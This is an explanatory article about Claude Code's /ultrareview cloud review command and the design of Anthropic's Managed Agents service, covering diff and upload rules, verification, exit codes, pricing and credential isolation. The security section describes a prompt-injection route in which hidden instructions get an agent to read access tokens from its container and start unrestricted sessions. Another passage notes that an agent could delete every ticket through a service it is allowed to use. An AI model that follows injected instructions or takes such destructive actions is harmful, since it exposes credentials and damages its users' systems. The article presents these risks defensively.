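# Claude Code's /ultrareview: parallel code review agents on Anthropic's cloud

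## What /ultrareview is and how it came about

/ultrareview is a command in Claude Code, the program Anthropic sells to developers for writing and changing code with its Claude models. A developer runs it before merging a change into a shared codebase. Claude Code sends the change to Anthropic's servers, where several AI agents look for bugs in it at the same time. The developer receives the bugs confirmed by a second check some minutes later. Anthropic released the command on April 16, 2026, and has since renamed it /code-review ultra, though the old name still works.

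Code review is much older than AI. In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change for mistakes before it becomes part of a program that other people depend on. The reviewer starts from the diff, the lines that the change adds or removes. On sites such as GitHub, the author puts the diff into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code, and colleagues comment on it until someone approves it.

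A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sometimes can't tell how serious a bug is. In a sample finding from Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, a function called parseExpiry, which seems to read when a user's login expires, returns 0 instead of raising an error when it receives malformed text. The line looks harmless in a diff, but its effect depends on how the rest of the program interprets 0. If 0 means "never expires", a garbled date gives someone a permanent login. If it means a date in 1970, the user just has to log in again. The sample grades the bug as minor, which would be fair in the second case but badly wrong in the first.

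An agent can find out by searching for every place that uses parseExpiry, or by writing a short test that feeds the function a garbled date. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, receives the result, and chooses again. The model only produces text, so a program called a harness has to carry out its requests and manage its input. Claude Code is a harness. Because an agent that runs commands can do damage, developers often confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

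Claude Code can run in a local session or a cloud session. In a local session, Claude Code and its tools run on the developer's own machine, and only the model runs on a provider's servers. In a cloud session, Claude Code and its tools also run remotely, by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. According to Anthropic's documentation, the work continues after the developer closes the laptop. Anthropic describes ultrareview as a cloud session that launches "a fleet of reviewer agents" in a sandbox.

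### Why reading code became the slow part

Agents write code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic had this problem itself. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year (200% growth). Reviewers skimmed many pull requests. Before Anthropic began using agents for code review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments.

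These figures come from a vendor's post announcing a paid reviewer, and the post doesn't define "code output". But the argument holds even if the exact number is quite uncertain, because unread code accumulates if writing code takes much less effort than before and reading it carefully doesn't.

Even small changes can be hard to review. In the same post, Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that would have broken authentication, though it was the sort of diff that normally gets a quick approval. Anthropic's agents flagged it, and the engineer admitted afterwards that they would have missed it. As with parseExpiry, the problem was the line's effect on the rest of the program, which takes time to check even when the diff is tiny.

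### From cloud sessions to /code-review ultra

The oldest part of /ultrareview is its use of cloud sessions, which Anthropic released on October 20, 2025, under their earlier name, Claude Code on the web. The release was a research preview, Anthropic's label for a public feature that may still change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025), a subscriber could connect a GitHub repository and describe a task for Anthropic's machines to do. Several tasks could run in parallel, each in its own sandbox with limits on network and file access.

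Code Review, a separate service for organizations, followed on March 9, 2026, according to Interview Kickstart's *Claude Code Now Uses AI Agents to Review Pull Requests*. When someone opens a pull request on GitHub, a team of agents searches it for bugs in parallel, checks its findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest. Anthropic modeled the service on a system it already used in-house. So by mid-March the company could run agents remotely and had a method for reviewing code with many of them. Ultrareview seems to combine the two for individual developers to use on demand.

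It was also further along than anyone outside Anthropic knew. On March 31, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on the npm package registry included a source map, a file from which anyone could recover the program's original code. Copies spread to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Nolan reported the leak the same day in Fortune's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). Anthropic attributed it to "human error, not a security breach".

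One surviving copy of the exposed source, Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, includes the code that launches an ultrareview, and BestHub's *Inside Claude Code* listed the command among the unreleased features. *Claude Code /ultrareview*, a later launch notice by rohanrecommends, gives 2.1.86 as the earliest version that works with the command, and that version is older than the exposed one. Developers apparently had the launch code on their machines for at least two weeks before Anthropic told them about the command.

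On April 8, Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in public beta. The hosted service gives developers a ready-made harness and sandboxes on Anthropic's infrastructure for running their own agents. Anthropic released ultrareview eight days later.

Anthropic released /ultrareview on April 16, 2026, the same day as its new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the command as an addition in version 2.1.111, dated April 16, and its *Release notes* (2026) give the same date for Opus 4.7. The model's launch post included the command under "Also launching today", with three free runs for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) later described ultrareview as "now in public research preview", which makes the release look several days later than it was. Anthropic's announcement didn't name the model the reviewers use, and the shared launch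 date doesn't establish that it is Opus 4.7.

Anthropic added `claude ultrareview`, a version for scripts and automated checks, in the week of April 27 (Anthropic, 2026). In the week of May 18, it added /code-review, a command for reviews on the developer's own machine (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Version 2.1.152 followed on May 26 and, according to Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.152 Major Updates* (2026), let /code-review apply its own fixes.

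By then Claude Code had so many review commands that users had trouble telling them apart. In late May, Boris, of the Claude Code team, agreed with a complaint about this on the forum Hacker News and wrote that the team was consolidating the commands into /code-review. Users would choose an effort level from low to max, or ultra, a more thorough and expensive option above max. As of October, Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* lists /code-review ultra as the command and /ultrareview as an alias. Anthropic (2026) still uses the old name in a changelog entry of October 30.

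On September 23, 2026, Anthropic moved cloud sessions from preview to general availability for Pro, Max and Team subscribers and some Enterprise seats. Ultrareview runs as a cloud session, but in late November 2026 Anthropic still labeled it a research preview in its documentation and warned that the feature, its price and its availability might change.

### Three reviewers with nearly the same name

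The consolidation simplified the menu but made the products easier to confuse. Plain /code-review runs a local review, while /code-review ultra starts a paid job in the cloud. Code Review, with capitals and no slash, is the GitHub service from March. Its method is close to ultrareview's, since both use a fleet of agents on Anthropic's infrastructure and check findings before reporting them.

They are easiest to tell apart by who starts the review. A developer can start a local /code-review, and so can Claude if someone asks it in plain language to look over the changes. Only a person's explicit command starts ultrareview, which makes sense because each run costs money. Code Review can run automatically once an organization's owner turns it on and chooses the repositories. The owner can have it review every new pull request, or even every later update to one.

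| | /code-review | /code-review ultra (ultrareview) | Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The developer's session | A cloud sandbox at Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| What starts it | A developer, or Claude on request | A developer's explicit command | A pull request event, or a comment on the pull request |
| Who can use it | Claude Code users | Users signed in with a claude.ai account, with some exclusions | Team and Enterprise organizations |
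| Where findings appear | In the conversation, or on request as comments | In the session, or on request as one comment on a GitHub pull request | As comments on the affected lines of the pull request |
| Typical duration | Seconds to a few minutes | 5 to 15 minutes | 20 minutes on average |
| Cost | Part of normal usage | Three free runs on some plans, then about $5 to $25 each | $15 to $25 on average |

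When ultrareview isn't available, such as when a company reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, typing /code-review ultra runs a local review instead, so using the command doesn't guarantee that a fleet of agents did the work. The local command also doesn't read REVIEW.md, the file where a team writes house rules for Code Review, according to Anthropic's documentation. An older command, /review, used to make a single pass over a GitHub pull request but is now another name for /code-review, so advice from the spring of 2026 may be out of date. Despite the shared name, Anthropic's Ultra subscription plan includes the same three free ultrareview runs as Pro and Max.

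### What remains to be settled

Ultrareview may not run on Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, although it launched eight days after that service and sends work to a fleet of hosted agents. In release week, Anthropic (2026) placed the parallel reviewers "on Claude Code on the web", a product that had been public for almost six months before Managed Agents. The exposed code also shows that ultrareview existed in some form before Managed Agents was on sale. But release dates are weak evidence about whether the two products share infrastructure. Anthropic may well have run Managed Agents internally before selling it, and it could have moved cloud sessions onto the same infrastructure without telling anyone.

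In the post about consolidating the commands, Boris wrote that ultra "reliably catches >99% of bugs", but he didn't say which bugs or how they were counted. Another commenter in the thread had used up the three free runs. The first found typos in text files, the second found six problems after the user had hinted at known bugs, and the third never started. Neither the 99% figure nor one user's three runs is much evidence of what a cloud fleet adds. A developer who already has the local review needs to know whether paying an extra $5 to $25 would catch bugs that the local review misses, and whether any such gain comes from the cloud, the number of agents or the checking of their findings.

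## How a review runs, according to the documentation

Anthropic documents in detail how an ultrareview run starts and ends, including which files leave the developer's machine, when a run counts against their free allowance, and the exit codes. It covers the review itself in a few sentences, without specifying how many agents will read the files or what instructions those agents have.

Suppose a developer has rewritten a website's login system, the kind of critical change Anthropic recommends the command for. The code is in a repository, a folder whose history is saved by the program git as a series of steps called commits. The developer did the work on a branch, a separate line of commits that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it. The branch changes 3,000 lines in 120 files. Before merging it, the developer types /code-review ultra.

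### Choosing the comparison

Claude Code first checks whether the developer has marked the folder as trusted. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic moved this check ahead of any use of git. Git can run programs named in a folder's configuration, so even asking for a diff is risky in a folder from a stranger.

Next, Claude Code compares the branch with a base, which is the repository's default branch (usually called main) unless the developer names another. Git finds the merge base, the latest commit that the two branches share. The diff covers the developer's changes since then, including uncommitted edits.

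If the login work began from a branch called `develop`, the developer can type `/code-review ultra develop` to leave out what that branch already contained. The base can also be a single commit, and then the review covers only what came after it. Claude Code fetches the base branch if the developer has no local copy, and suggests the closest name if they mistype it.

Claude Code reads a single word after the command as a branch or a pull request. It treats a longer phrase, such as "check my auth changes", as a note, which doesn't narrow the review. According to Anthropic, Claude keeps the note and relates the findings to it once they arrive, so the reviewer agents may never see it. To narrow the review, the developer needs a closer base or a smaller branch.

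### The size check

Claude Code then measures the diff. By default, a review can cover up to 500 changed files and 8,000 changed lines, though Anthropic warns that these limits can change. The login branch is well within both.

A branch with 9,200 changed lines is too large, even if it touches only a few files. Claude Code rejects it before the cloud session starts, so the attempt costs nothing and doesn't use a free run. The error message lists the current limits, the size of the diff and the files with the most changed lines.

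The developer can then try a closer base, as Anthropic suggests. If 2,000 of the 9,200 lines were already on develop, comparing the branch with develop leaves 7,200 and the review can start. Otherwise they can split the branch, beginning with the files named in the error message. If one of those is a generated file with 3,000 changed lines, moving it to its own branch leaves 6,200. Opening a pull request doesn't help, because the same limits apply.

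If a branch is split, an agent that sees only one half will probably miss a bug that depends on code in both, a drawback Anthropic doesn't mention. Where the commits are in a sensible order, it may be better to keep the branch whole and use a commit partway along it as the base. The agents can then still read the earlier work in the repository, although it is outside the diff. That work needs its own review, which the developer can get by making a branch that ends at the base commit.

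The diff is empty if the developer runs the command on main with nothing uncommitted, or on a branch whose commits are all already in main. Claude Code then stops, explains which of these happened and suggests a fix, such as switching to the branch with the work on it.

The two branches may also have no common ancestor. If Claude Code can verify that the local copy has its full history, it can review every tracked file in the repository, once the developer agrees. The usual size limits still apply, so this works only for small repositories. If Claude Code can't verify the history, it normally stops, because a common ancestor may exist but be missing from the local copy. Anthropic recommends downloading the full history with `git fetch --unshallow origin` and trying again.

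A repository's first commit has no earlier commit to compare with, so Claude Code reviews all of its files after confirmation. If a checkout has commits but no branches, the review fails because git can't package the checkout for upload. Creating a branch fixes this.

### What leaves the machine

If the diff passes, a dialog shows the scope of the review, the remaining free runs and the estimated cost. For the login branch, the scope includes 120 files and 3,000 lines. The review starts only after the developer confirms.

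Claude Code then packs the repository into a git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history, and uploads it to the sandbox. For a complete clone, the bundle includes the history of every branch, plus uncommitted changes to the files that git tracks. Agents need the surrounding code to judge a changed line, as the parseExpiry example showed, but old history can contain things that nobody remembers. If someone committed a password three years ago and deleted it the next day, the password is still in the history and is uploaded too.

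The bundle has to be under 100 MB. If it is larger, Claude Code retries with only the current branch, and then with a single snapshot of the current files and no history. If the snapshot is still too large, the upload fails. The limit applies to the repository, not the change, so the upload can fail even for a one-line fix that passes the size check.

Claude Code leaves out untracked files, which are files in the folder that the developer has never added to git. This protects many secrets, since developers usually tell git to ignore the files where they keep passwords. But if the developer forgets to run `git add` on a new source file, the agents get code that depends on a file they don't have, and they might report a bug that exists only in their copy.

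Some repositories track files with names typical of credentials or keys, such as `.env`, `id_rsa`, and files ending in `.pem` or `.tfvars`. How `/ultrareview` handles uncommitted changes in these files depends on the operating system.

| State of the file | What Claude Code uploads |
|---|---|
| Untracked, whatever its name | Nothing |
| Committed, whatever its name | The committed version |
| Tracked, ordinary name, with uncommitted changes | The file with its changes |
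| Tracked, credential-like name, with uncommitted changes, on macOS, Linux or WSL | The committed version, or nothing if the developer never committed the file |
| Tracked, credential-like name, with uncommitted changes, on native Windows | The file with its changes |

Results can differ on the same laptop depending on whether Claude Code runs in native Windows or in WSL, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. On macOS, Linux and WSL, Claude Code shows a notice listing the files whose changes it left behind. On native Windows, Anthropic advises developers to stash or revert any edits they don't want in the cloud before starting.

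An earlier version of these rules, in Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, had another exception. Claude Code uploaded credential-like changes from a linked worktree (a second working folder for the same repository) or a submodule (a repository nested inside another), and listed those files. The current rules don't include this exception, and Claude Code on macOS, Linux and WSL now rejects an upload that starts inside a submodule.

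Even where the protection works, it depends on the file's name, so an uncommitted password in a file called settings.py is uploaded with everything else. On macOS, Linux and WSL, Claude Code also leaves out uncommitted changes to files that git transforms before storing them. Some teams use this git feature to encrypt secrets (Anthropic's example), so the file is readable on the developer's disk but not in the committed version. If Claude Code can't work out which files git transforms, it cancels the whole upload, because a readable secret might otherwise reach the cloud.

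### Reviewing a pull request instead

The developer can avoid uploading files from their machine by reviewing a pull request. If they push the login branch to GitHub and open pull request 1234, /code-review ultra 1234 reviews that version. The sandbox clones the code from github.com using the GitHub account connected to the developer's Claude account. Claude Code checks before launch that this account can read the repository, and a rejected launch costs nothing.

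The sandbox doesn't hold the developer's real GitHub password or token either. According to Anthropic, git inside the sandbox uses a limited credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps it for the real one. An agent that misbehaved, or followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, couldn't simply read the real token and send it elsewhere.

When a repository exceeds the 100 MB limit for bundling, Anthropic suggests pushing the branch, opening a draft pull request and using pull request mode. That mode works only on github.com. Companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server, GitHub's software for a customer's own machines, have to review a local branch. An older version of the documentation listed Enterprise Server as supported in pull request mode, so teams may find instructions that no longer work.

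Pull request mode seems the safer choice for code that is already on GitHub. It can't pick up files from the developer's machine by mistake, and the agents see the same version as the human reviewers. However, it ignores edits the developer hasn't pushed. Branch mode is more useful earlier, when the developer wants to find bugs before showing the work to anyone.

### The search and the second check

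Once the code is in the sandbox, the agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Anthropic promises that "every reported finding is independently reproduced and verified", and says this step keeps the results focused on real bugs rather than style. Anthropic's April changelog entry described the method as "parallel multi-agent analysis and critique". "Critique" could mean that agents argue against each other's findings, which is different from running the code to see whether it fails.

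Anthropic's user documentation for ultrareview doesn't specify how many agents run, what instructions they get or which model they use. It also doesn't explain whether the agents divide the diff or each read all of it. These details matter for judging the product, because ten agents with the same instructions might mostly find the same bugs, while ten with different instructions could find a wider range of bugs but might also raise more false alarms.

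The word "reproduced" is the hardest part to interpret. A short test can trigger some bugs, such as the one in parseExpiry. Others appear only when two requests arrive at the same instant, or only with a company's real customer data, and an agent may have no way to reproduce them.

The sandbox determines what an agent can run. Anthropic gives each hosted cloud session a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It runs Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, and comes with common programming tools. By default, it can reach public package registries and a list of other approved sites. It doesn't include programs that the developer installed only on their own machine. An agent can run the tests of many web applications in this setup, but it can't reproduce a bug that appears only on a Mac or run a test that needs a database inside the company's network.

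So either ultrareview drops bugs it can't reproduce by running the code, or "reproduced" sometimes means something weaker, such as a second agent reading the code and reaching the same conclusion. The first would miss real bugs, and the second would let more false positives through. Anthropic doesn't say which it does.

The documentation for Code Review, the GitHub service with a similar design, comes closest to answering this. Its agents specialize in different kinds of problem, and the service then compares what they suspect with "actual code behavior", which could mean running the code. Anthropic also suggests a rule for teams that want fewer false positives. Any claim about what code does must cite a file and line, and "an inference from naming" isn't enough. Teams wouldn't need this rule if the service always ran the code before reporting a bug, so at least some of Code Review's findings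 are probably verified only by reading the code.

Ultrareview may well work the same way, but this is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't claim that the two products share a verification step. Developers should check whether the explanation of an ultrareview finding describes a failed test or only an argument from the code, and be more careful with the latter.

### Getting the findings back

A review usually takes 5 to 15 minutes (an older version of the documentation gave 5 to 10), and the developer can keep working in the same session while it runs. When the review ends, the confirmed findings appear in that session as a notification. Each finding has a file location and an explanation, so the developer can ask Claude to fix the problem.

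They can also start the review with `/code-review ultra --fix`, which has Claude apply the findings to the working files as soon as they arrive. This saves a step, but the developer can't reject a false positive before the code changes. Reading the findings first seems wiser for code such as a login system, because Anthropic explains so little about verification.

Before launching a review of a pull request, the developer can choose to have the findings posted as a comment on GitHub. Claude Code keeps this choice only while the session is open. If the developer closes the session before the review ends, nothing appears on GitHub, even if they resume the conversation later.

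The developer can stop a review from the /tasks menu, but a stopped review returns no findings, even if it had already confirmed some bugs, and it still uses up a free run. Archiving the cloud session on Anthropic's website before the review finishes has much the same effect, and Claude reports that someone stopped the review.

Changing accounts is easier to recover from. If the developer signs in to a different Claude account or organization during a review, Claude reports that it can't find the session. The review may still be running under the first account, and the developer can sign back in to that account and run `claude --resume` to reconnect. Claude gives the same message when someone has deleted the cloud session, but then the developer can't reconnect.

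### Running a review from a script

Teams can use `claude ultrareview` in a script to run reviews automatically, for example each time someone proposes a change. It starts the same kind of review, waits for it to finish and prints the findings. `claude -p '/code-review ultra'` is unsuitable for scripts because it launches the cloud review and exits without waiting for the result.

The trust check can stop a scripted run, because a script can't answer the prompt. Even on a developer's own machine, Claude Code doesn't show the prompt when output is sent to a file, and a run in an untrusted folder ends with an error. The `--trust-workspace` option skips the prompt, but it is dangerous in a folder that contains a stranger's code. Anthropic therefore recommends reviewing an untrusted pull request from a branch that the team trusts. The sandbox clones the pull request, so the stranger's code never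 has to be on the local machine.

With the `--json` option, the command prints the raw contents of `bugs.json`, which another program can read. Progress messages go to a separate output channel so they don't mix with the data.

A script also receives an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success, and many code-checking tools return another number when they find a problem. Automated systems rely on this to let a change through on 0 and block it on any other number. `claude ultrareview` uses its exit codes differently.

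| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The review completed, with or without findings |
| 1 | The review didn't launch, someone stopped it, the cloud session failed, the time limit passed, or the folder wasn't trusted |
| 130 | Someone pressed Ctrl-C during the run |

A team that uses the exit code to decide what to merge could let bugs through and block good changes. If the fleet confirms six bugs in the login branch, the code is 0 and the branch passes. If the cloud session crashes, the code is 1 and the system blocks the change, even if the fleet would have found nothing. To block changes with bugs, the script has to read the findings.

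That takes some care, because the ultrareview guide doesn't describe the fields of bugs.json, and the feature is still in preview, so its output could change. Code Review is easier to automate. It attaches a short summary to each pull request with the number of findings at each severity level, and Anthropic documents how to read that summary from a script. With either service, an empty list of findings means only that the agents confirmed no bugs.

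By default, `claude ultrareview` waits up to 45 minutes, three times the upper end of the usual duration, and `--timeout` changes the limit. When the limit passes, the command stops waiting and returns 1. The review may continue in the cloud, but its findings never reach the terminal. Running the command again starts a new review rather than reconnecting to the old one, and the new review uses another free run or costs money. Many automated systems retry failed steps by default, so a team should turn that off for this command, or a slow review could leave it paying for several reviews of the same change.

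## How Managed Agents runs an agent

When an agent works alone in the cloud for fifteen minutes or several hours, something has to record what it has done and restart it if a machine fails. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which ultrareview may or may not run on, does both. *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering article Anthropic published on April 8, the day the service launched, explains the first design, the trouble it caused, and the design that replaced it.

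### Everything in one container

Anthropic's engineers first put each agent in a single container, an isolated package of software and files that runs on a server. The container held the session (the record of the run), the harness and the sandbox. With everything in one container, the harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between the parts. Earlier models also weren't good enough at choosing between several environments, so a single one was enough.

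But the parts failed together. If a container crashed forty minutes into a job, the record of the job was lost too. If a container stopped responding, an engineer had to get it working again. Anthropic likens these containers to "pets", a server administration term for servers that need individual care, as opposed to "cattle", which an engineer can replace at any time.

Failures were also hard to diagnose. Engineers could watch the events coming out of a container, but a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To learn more, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data. In practice, Anthropic writes, "we lacked the ability to debug".

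The most serious problem was security, because code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as credentials such as access tokens for other services. An attacker who hid instructions in text that Claude would read, which is called prompt injection, only had to get Claude to look at its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start unrestricted sessions and assign them work. Anthropic could have issued tokens with fewer permissions, but that relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which becomes less reliable as models improve.

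Finally, the model couldn't start generating text until the container had cloned the repository, started its processes and fetched the waiting events from Anthropic's servers. Every session had this delay, even if the agent never ran any code.

### Taking the parts out

Anthropic's solution was to separate the three parts so that each could fail, or change, without the others.

- The session became a log stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. It is append-only, so the system can add events but never rewrite old ones.
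- The harness moved out of the container and became replaceable.
- The sandbox became disposable, so the system can build a new one after a crash.

Anthropic calls the model and its harness the "brain", and the sandboxes and other tools the "hands".

Anthropic chose this design partly for reliability and partly because it expects to keep rewriting its harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of room for text, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless code. Anthropic compares its approach to an operating system, where the command for reading a file stayed the same while the disks behind it changed completely. A few simple calls connect the parts of Managed Agents, and engineers can replace the part on either side of a call.

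### One run with two crashes

Suppose a developer has built a bug-fixing agent on Managed Agents and asks it to repair parseExpiry, the function that returned 0 for a garbled date. The request goes into the session log. A harness picks it up and calls Claude, which can start thinking about the problem without waiting for a container to be created.

When Claude requests the file, the harness calls `execute(name, input)` with a tool's name and input, and gets a string back. The harness uses this call for every tool, so it doesn't depend on what kind of machine runs the tool. This is the first request that needs a sandbox, so the system now creates a container from a standard recipe, `provision({resources})`. Throughout the run, the harness logs events with `emitEvent(id, event)`.

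Claude changes the function so that it raises an error, then runs the tests, which use too much memory and crash the container. In the first design, this would have ended the session. Now the harness treats the crash as a failed tool call and reports the error to Claude, much as it would report a mistyped file name. When Claude retries, `provision` builds a new container.

That container comes from the recipe, so it may not include the edit to parseExpiry. Anthropic's article doesn't explain what happens to unsaved work, but the edit is in the log, so Claude could make it again. The current service may preserve the edit, since *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists the state of the sandbox among the things Anthropic stores on its servers.

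Next, the harness crashes. It held nothing that the run depends on, so the system starts another with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness gets the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. The developer might notice a pause, but the agent doesn't have to start over.

Anthropic doesn't discuss one gap in this scheme. If a harness crashes after the sandbox has carried out a command but before `emitEvent` has recorded the result, the log won't show whether the command finished. The replacement harness might then run it again, which does no harm if the command runs tests, but could send an email or charge a customer twice. Most systems that recover from a log have a version of this problem, and developers usually deal with it by making important actions safe to repeat.

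The last call, `getEvents()`, is useful even when nothing crashes. A long run produces more text than fits in the context window, which is the amount a model can take in at once. Harnesses usually summarize or drop old events, but it is hard to know which details will matter later. In Managed Agents, summarizing or dropping events changes only what Claude sees at that moment. The full log remains, and `getEvents()can fetch any stretch of it. If Claude's context no longer includes the reason it rejected an earlier fix for parseExpiry, the harness can fetch the events just before that decision.

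### Keeping credentials away from the code

Moving the harness out of the container also let Anthropic keep credentials away from the code that Claude writes. Anthropic uses different methods for git and for other services.

While setting up the sandbox, the system uses the repository's access token to clone the code and connects the token to the local copy's git remote. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic's stated aim is that tokens are "never reachable from the sandbox", but the article doesn't explain how this setup achieves that. Git can store a token in a configuration file, which any program in the sandbox could read. Anthropic presumably avoids this, perhaps with a proxy outside the sandbox like the one it describes for Claude Code's cloud sessions.

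Many other services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to models. The developer stores the credential for such a service in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude uses one of the service's tools, the request goes to a proxy, which identifies the session, takes the credential from the vault and contacts the service itself, so even the harness never has the credential. *securing claude managed agents*, an analysis by the security company Pluto Security, calls the vault the architecture's strongest security property and adds that nobody can read a stored secret back through the API.

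Some programs expect to find a key in an environment variable, a named value that they read when they run. For these programs, the sandbox contains only a placeholder. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the system replaces the placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, an Anthropic post about vaults and scheduled runs, explains that the developer also registers the domains that the key can reach. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending the variable to another site, the attacker should receive only the useless placeholder.

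None of this stops an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. An agent with access to a company's ticketing system could delete every ticket without having the token, because the proxy supplies it. Developers still have to decide what each credential permits, and they can require a person to confirm certain tool calls.

### What the latency figures measure

Anthropic reports that time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing its first piece of text, fell with the new design. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

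Anthropic doesn't publish the actual times. If the median had been 10 seconds, it would now be about 4. If the slowest twentieth of sessions had waited at least a minute, that cutoff would now be under 6 seconds. The slowest sessions improved most, probably because large repositories or other factors had delayed their container setup. The model no longer waits for that setup before it starts.

The figures are plausible, but they measure only how soon an agent starts, not how many bugs it finds or how many of its findings are false positives. A question that needs no code gets an answer sooner, but a session that needs a container still has to wait for it when Claude first asks to use it. An agent that reviews code needs the files almost immediately, so most of the wait may move from before the first token to just after it. Even a saving of 30 seconds would be only 5% of a ten-minute job.

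### What the developer sets up

Developers who use Managed Agents never make calls like `wake` or `provision` themselves. They work with a simpler set of objects.

In this API, an agent is a saved definition that includes the model, its instructions and the tools it may use. An environment describes where the agent works, including the software to install and the network access to allow. A session is one run of an agent in an environment. The developer's program and the session communicate through events, such as user messages, tool results and status changes. The program can also send new instructions or interrupt the agent while it works.

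A team could define its bug-fixing agent once and start a new session for every bug report. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, sessions can share an environment, but each gets a fresh Linux container. A container has up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space, according to *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of personal notes on the official documentation. That is enough for many test suites, but a large build could run out of memory or disk space.

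A session is always running, idle, rescheduled or terminated. A rescheduled session has hit a temporary error, and the system is retrying it automatically. This status is probably all that a developer sees of a crash like the ones above. According to Anthropic's *Reference*, each organization can make up to 300 requests a minute to create things such as sessions, and up to 1,200 a minute to read them.

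### Several agents in one session

At launch, agents could direct other agents only in a research preview that developers had to request. Anthropic moved this feature, multi-agent orchestration, to public beta on May 6, 2026. A lead agent divides the work and gives each piece to a specialist, which can have its own model, instructions and tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the post that announced the beta, gives as one example Netflix, whose agent analyzes logs from hundreds of software builds in parallel and looks for problems that recur across them.

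Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that the agents share one sandbox, one set of files and the session's vault credentials. Each agent has its own thread with a separate conversation history, so a specialist doesn't see the lead agent's reasoning unless the lead includes it in a message. This can help when one agent checks another's work, because the checker doesn't start from the first agent's conclusions.

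Sharing files is convenient, but if one agent edits parseExpiry while another is running the tests, the second agent may report a failure that neither version of the code would cause on its own. Anthropic's engineering article describes a more flexible system in which each brain can use many sandboxes, but in the documented feature all the agents share one. Developers who want agents to try different changes at the same time may be better off with separate sessions.

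Specialists can't create specialists of their own. A lead agent can choose from up to 20 saved agents and have up to 25 threads open at once, including idle ones. It can also use several copies of the same agent or create a new one as needed. Anthropic's sample configuration has an "engineering lead" on Claude Opus 5.5 that assigns code review and test writing to agents on the much cheaper Haiku 5.5.

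For larger jobs, an agent can write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic calls this a dynamic workflow, and its agents don't count toward the limit of 25. In one suggested prompt, each contract in a pile gets its own agent, then a second agent rereads every contract for anything the first one missed. Developers would have to ask for that second reading.

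Cost is also a risk for developers, because the lead agent decides when to start a workflow and doesn't need approval. They can ask it to wait for permission, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces the request. A spending limit does pause the work when spending reaches it, though the developer has to set the limit when creating the session.

### Price and status

Managed Agents charges for the model's tokens at the normal rates, plus $0.08 for each hour a session runs. Anthropic measures running time to the millisecond and doesn't charge for idle time, such as when a session is waiting for a person to reply. The hourly rate hasn't changed since launch.

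In a worked example from Anthropic's *Pricing*, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 50,000 at $4 per million | $0.20 |
| Output tokens | 15,000 at $20 per million | $0.30 |
| Running time | 1 hour at $0.08 | $0.08 |

If 40,000 of the input tokens come from a cache of text that the model has already processed, the total falls to about $0.43. Many real sessions will cost far more. An agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so an hour of work on a large codebase can easily use more than 50,000 input tokens. The hourly charge would still be 8 cents. Since Anthropic bills by the session, running ten agents in one session probably doesn't multiply that charge, but each agent uses tokens. Anthropic's 50% discount for batch requests doesn't apply.

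In November 2026, Managed Agents was still in beta. The hosted service can't qualify for Anthropic's zero data retention option, under which the company doesn't keep a customer's data, because the design depends on a stored log. It also isn't eligible for use with health records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Developers can delete a session when they finish with it.

### Running the agent somewhere else

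Because the harness reaches a sandbox only through a simple call, the sandbox can be on someone else's servers. Anthropic has since made it possible to move the harness too. Customers had four options by early December 2026.

| Option | Harness and session log | Code and tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic's infrastructure | Beta |
| Self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic's infrastructure | The customer's servers, or a sandbox provider | Beta |
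| Self-hosted service | The customer's servers or cloud | The customer's servers or cloud | Private beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | A service that Amazon operates | The customer's Amazon account | Preview |

With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer runs a program called a worker on its own machines. Anthropic puts each new session in a queue. The worker takes the session from the queue, runs the tool calls Claude requests and returns the results. The worker only makes outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to Anthropic. If no worker is available, the session waits in the queue.

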